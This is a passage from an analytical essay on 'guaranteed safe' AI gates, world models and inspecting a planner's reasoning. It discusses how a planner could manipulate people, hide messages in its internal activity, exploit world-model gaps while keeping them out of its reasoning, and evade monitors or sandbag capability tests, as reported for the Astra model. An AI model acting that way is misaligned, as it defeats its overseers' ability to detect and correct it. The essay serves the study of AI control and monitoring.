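Dalrymple had already argued about this with two critics. One of them, Wei Dai, commented under Dalrymple's 2023 list that AI propaganda that makes everyone "effectively insane" was among the hardest catastrophes to specify, since a gate would need a way to identify arguments that mislead people. Dalrymple replied that his gate would accept only proofs that a policy meets the specification, and that the world model would assume little about human behaviour. He added that the planner's score would fall if the world diverged from how it would have developed without powerful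 AI. Wei Dai answered that any useful plan has countless side effects on the future, and he couldn't see how the penalty would permit those and still exclude propaganda.

Part of Dalrymple's answer depends on what the planner knows. In a comment collected in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies* (davidad is his online name), he describes training a new policy that learns about the world only from simulations in the written world model. Such a planner would have trouble exploiting facts about psychology that the world model omits. A language model doesn't have this limitation, because it has learned from human writing.

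In another exchange, davidad suggested that the most capable systems should influence people's minds only through the results of goals agreed in advance. Robots could install solar panels, for example, and talk to people only from a highly structured script. Joe Collman objected that a malicious system could still manipulate people indirectly, so the proposal didn't give him the assurance he wanted from something called "guaranteed safe". He added that a penalty on complexity might not help, because a planner can mislead people by leaving information out.

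Ammann concedes much of this by leaving chatbots and individual behaviour outside the approach's scope. She makes an exception for crowds, whose behaviour the law of large numbers can make predictable. If each of a million households independently has a 1% chance of running a kettle, the number of kettles on will usually be within 200 of 10,000. But a message that reached every household at once could make their choices correlated. Hatfield-Dodds complained in the comments that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the method is feasible, but cite the risks of current AI to argue that it is important.

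Inspection could help here even without a complete model of psychology. A planner that schedules deliveries doesn't need to predict how its operators will feel about the schedule, so finding such a prediction inside it would be a warning sign. But inspection also gives the planner another way to send information to people. The commenter who proposed the limit of *N* bits warned that an AI system could arrange its internal activity as a message to whoever was studying it. A 3,000-character page of written reasoning can carry up to 24,000 bits, so reading it would defeat the purpose of a one-bit limit on the answer. An automated inspector that reports only "pass" or "stop" would limit how much information reaches people, but they would then have to trust the inspector.

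### Gaps that the planner knows about

Inspecting the planner can also reveal errors in the world model. In the example of the car with worn tyres, the gate approved bursts of acceleration that left too little room to stop. If the planner's reasoning included the worn tyres and the gate's outdated braking figure, engineers could correct the model before the car moved. The gate's own records would contain only a series of approvals close to the limit.

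After a refusal, the gate can report which condition failed, but not whether the planner misjudged the distance or was testing what it could get away with. After a crash, engineers would correct the braking figure, but they would also want to know whether the planner had come across the gap by chance or looked for it deliberately, because a planner that had looked for one gap would probably look for the next. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* notes OpenAI's statement that reading a model's reasoning has already helped researchers reduce misaligned behaviour.

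This works only if the planner represents the gap in some form. A search can exploit a gap without representing it, as happened on the door task, so an inspection that finds nothing is weak evidence that the world model is complete.

Dalrymple's more fundamental objection is that two planners are equally safe if they give the same output for every input, whatever happens inside them. He makes an exception for attackers who tamper with a network's weights directly. The argument is sound, but engineers never see the output for every input, and a planner's internal workings are evidence of how it will behave on the inputs they haven't seen.

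He also argues that a useful network will always be larger than people's understanding of it, much as skill at chess is more complicated than the rules. An automatic verifier can work with the whole network, which is a good reason to prefer a proof about the policy where one is possible. A gate that checks only outputs has no such proof, so inspecting the planner could still add something.

### How well inspection works now

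When ARIA published its first thesis, a supporter wrote in *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture* that ambitious attempts to interpret language models seemed "very unlikely to work out". Results since then have been better than predicted, but still modest. Dingeto's 2026 lie detector and the anomaly detectors that Johnston and colleagues tested in 2025 are useful for directing an investigation, but they make far too many mistakes to replace a gate.

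Reading a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, looked more promising for a while, because some evidence from early 2026 suggested that models had little control over it. *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) describes a study that OpenAI published in March. Researchers gave 13 models more than 13,000 tasks with simple instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters, and the models usually failed to follow those instructions. A model that can't keep a given word out of its reasoning would presumably also struggle to keep a plan out of it.

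Six months later, this evidence no longer applied to OpenAI's newest model. According to the trade news site Forkast, a measure of control over the chain of thought rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) states that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card, which reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability and lower results at most output lengths.

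OpenAI notes that the findings come largely from tests in which researchers instructed the model to evade monitoring. Without those instructions, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning concealed inside ordinary text, and suggests that evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

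These results are reassuring about Astra's usual behaviour, but they weaken the main evidence for relying on its written reasoning. If the flags depend partly on the chain of thought, fewer flags may mean better behaviour, poorer monitoring or both. A gate also has to work when the planner is trying to defeat it, and the instructed tests come closest to that situation. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

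Future model architectures may make this worse. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes Astra's use of looped Transformers, which run signals through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation without producing any text. Several safety experts told the magazine they worried less about Astra than about competitors taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

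### When one cause defeats both checks

An unreliable inspection can still be valuable alongside a gate if it catches different mistakes. The probability that both miss a harmful plan is

P(gate misses) × P(inspection misses, given that the gate missed).

Suppose a gate wrongly approves 100 out of 10,000 harmful plans, and inspection misses a fifth of harmful plans overall. If the failures are independent, inspection misses a fifth of those 100, so only 20 harmful plans get through. But inspection's miss rate on those 100 could be much higher than its overall rate. If they are the plans that inspectors find hardest to recognise as harmful, 90 might get through, and inspection would add very little.

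It is reasonable to assume that the gate and inspection fail independently when the cause is an ordinary engineering mistake. A wrong braking figure in the world model doesn't affect whether inspectors can read the planner. If the planner has detected the worn tyres and has no incentive to hide this, inspection has a fair chance of finding a gap in the world model that the gate can't detect.

Both methods can fail when the relevant facts are unknown. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that the function of about 40% of human RNA is unknown. An inspector might correctly work out that a planner chose a DNA sequence because it affects one of these molecules, and still not know whether the effect was harmful. The world model would lack that fact too. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the guaranteed-safe AI proposal, replied under Ammann's post that he had in mind a list of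 permitted sequences from something like a biosafety board. With such a list, the gate doesn't need to predict what an unknown sequence would do, but it also blocks any useful sequence that the board hasn't examined.

Ammann limits the missing-knowledge problem by restricting the approach to AI systems that can't discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. The gate can't establish that a planner has this limit. Developers would normally rely on capability tests for that, but Astra could underperform when told to without the tests detecting it. An argument for leaving the planner uninspected may therefore first require reliable evidence of what the planner can do.

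The gate and the planner can fail together because they share information, even if the planner isn't deceptive. If a robber puts a photograph in front of the vault's camera, both may conclude that the diamond is safe. Inspectors would then find an honest planner with a false belief. Shared tools cause a similar problem when the world model is as opaque as the planner.

The most worrying common cause of failure is a planner that deliberately evades both checks. It would choose plans that exploit a gap in the world model, and it would keep evidence of this out of its reasoning. The plans the world-model check missed would then be the ones the planner had hidden most carefully, so multiplying the two checks' average failure rates would badly understate the risk that both fail.

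Commenters under Ammann's post disagreed about whether to compare her approach to a slice of Swiss cheese, a safeguard with gaps that other safeguards can cover. One who favoured the comparison argued that proofs about the gate's components limit the remaining errors to the world model and the specification. Inspectors can then look for signs that the planner uses facts missing from the model, such as the state of the tyres, which is a narrower and more manageable task than establishing whether the planner is trustworthy in general.

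If inspection can stop a plan but never approve one the gate has refused, its mistakes mostly cause delays, provided that stopping is safe. With false alarms on 2% of harmless schedules, the warehouse would need a backup schedule about once every 50 days. The alarms become less useful if developers also train the planner to avoid them, because the planner can learn to hide its reasons as well as to choose better plans. Keeping at least one inspection method out of training would give developers a way to notice such hiding.
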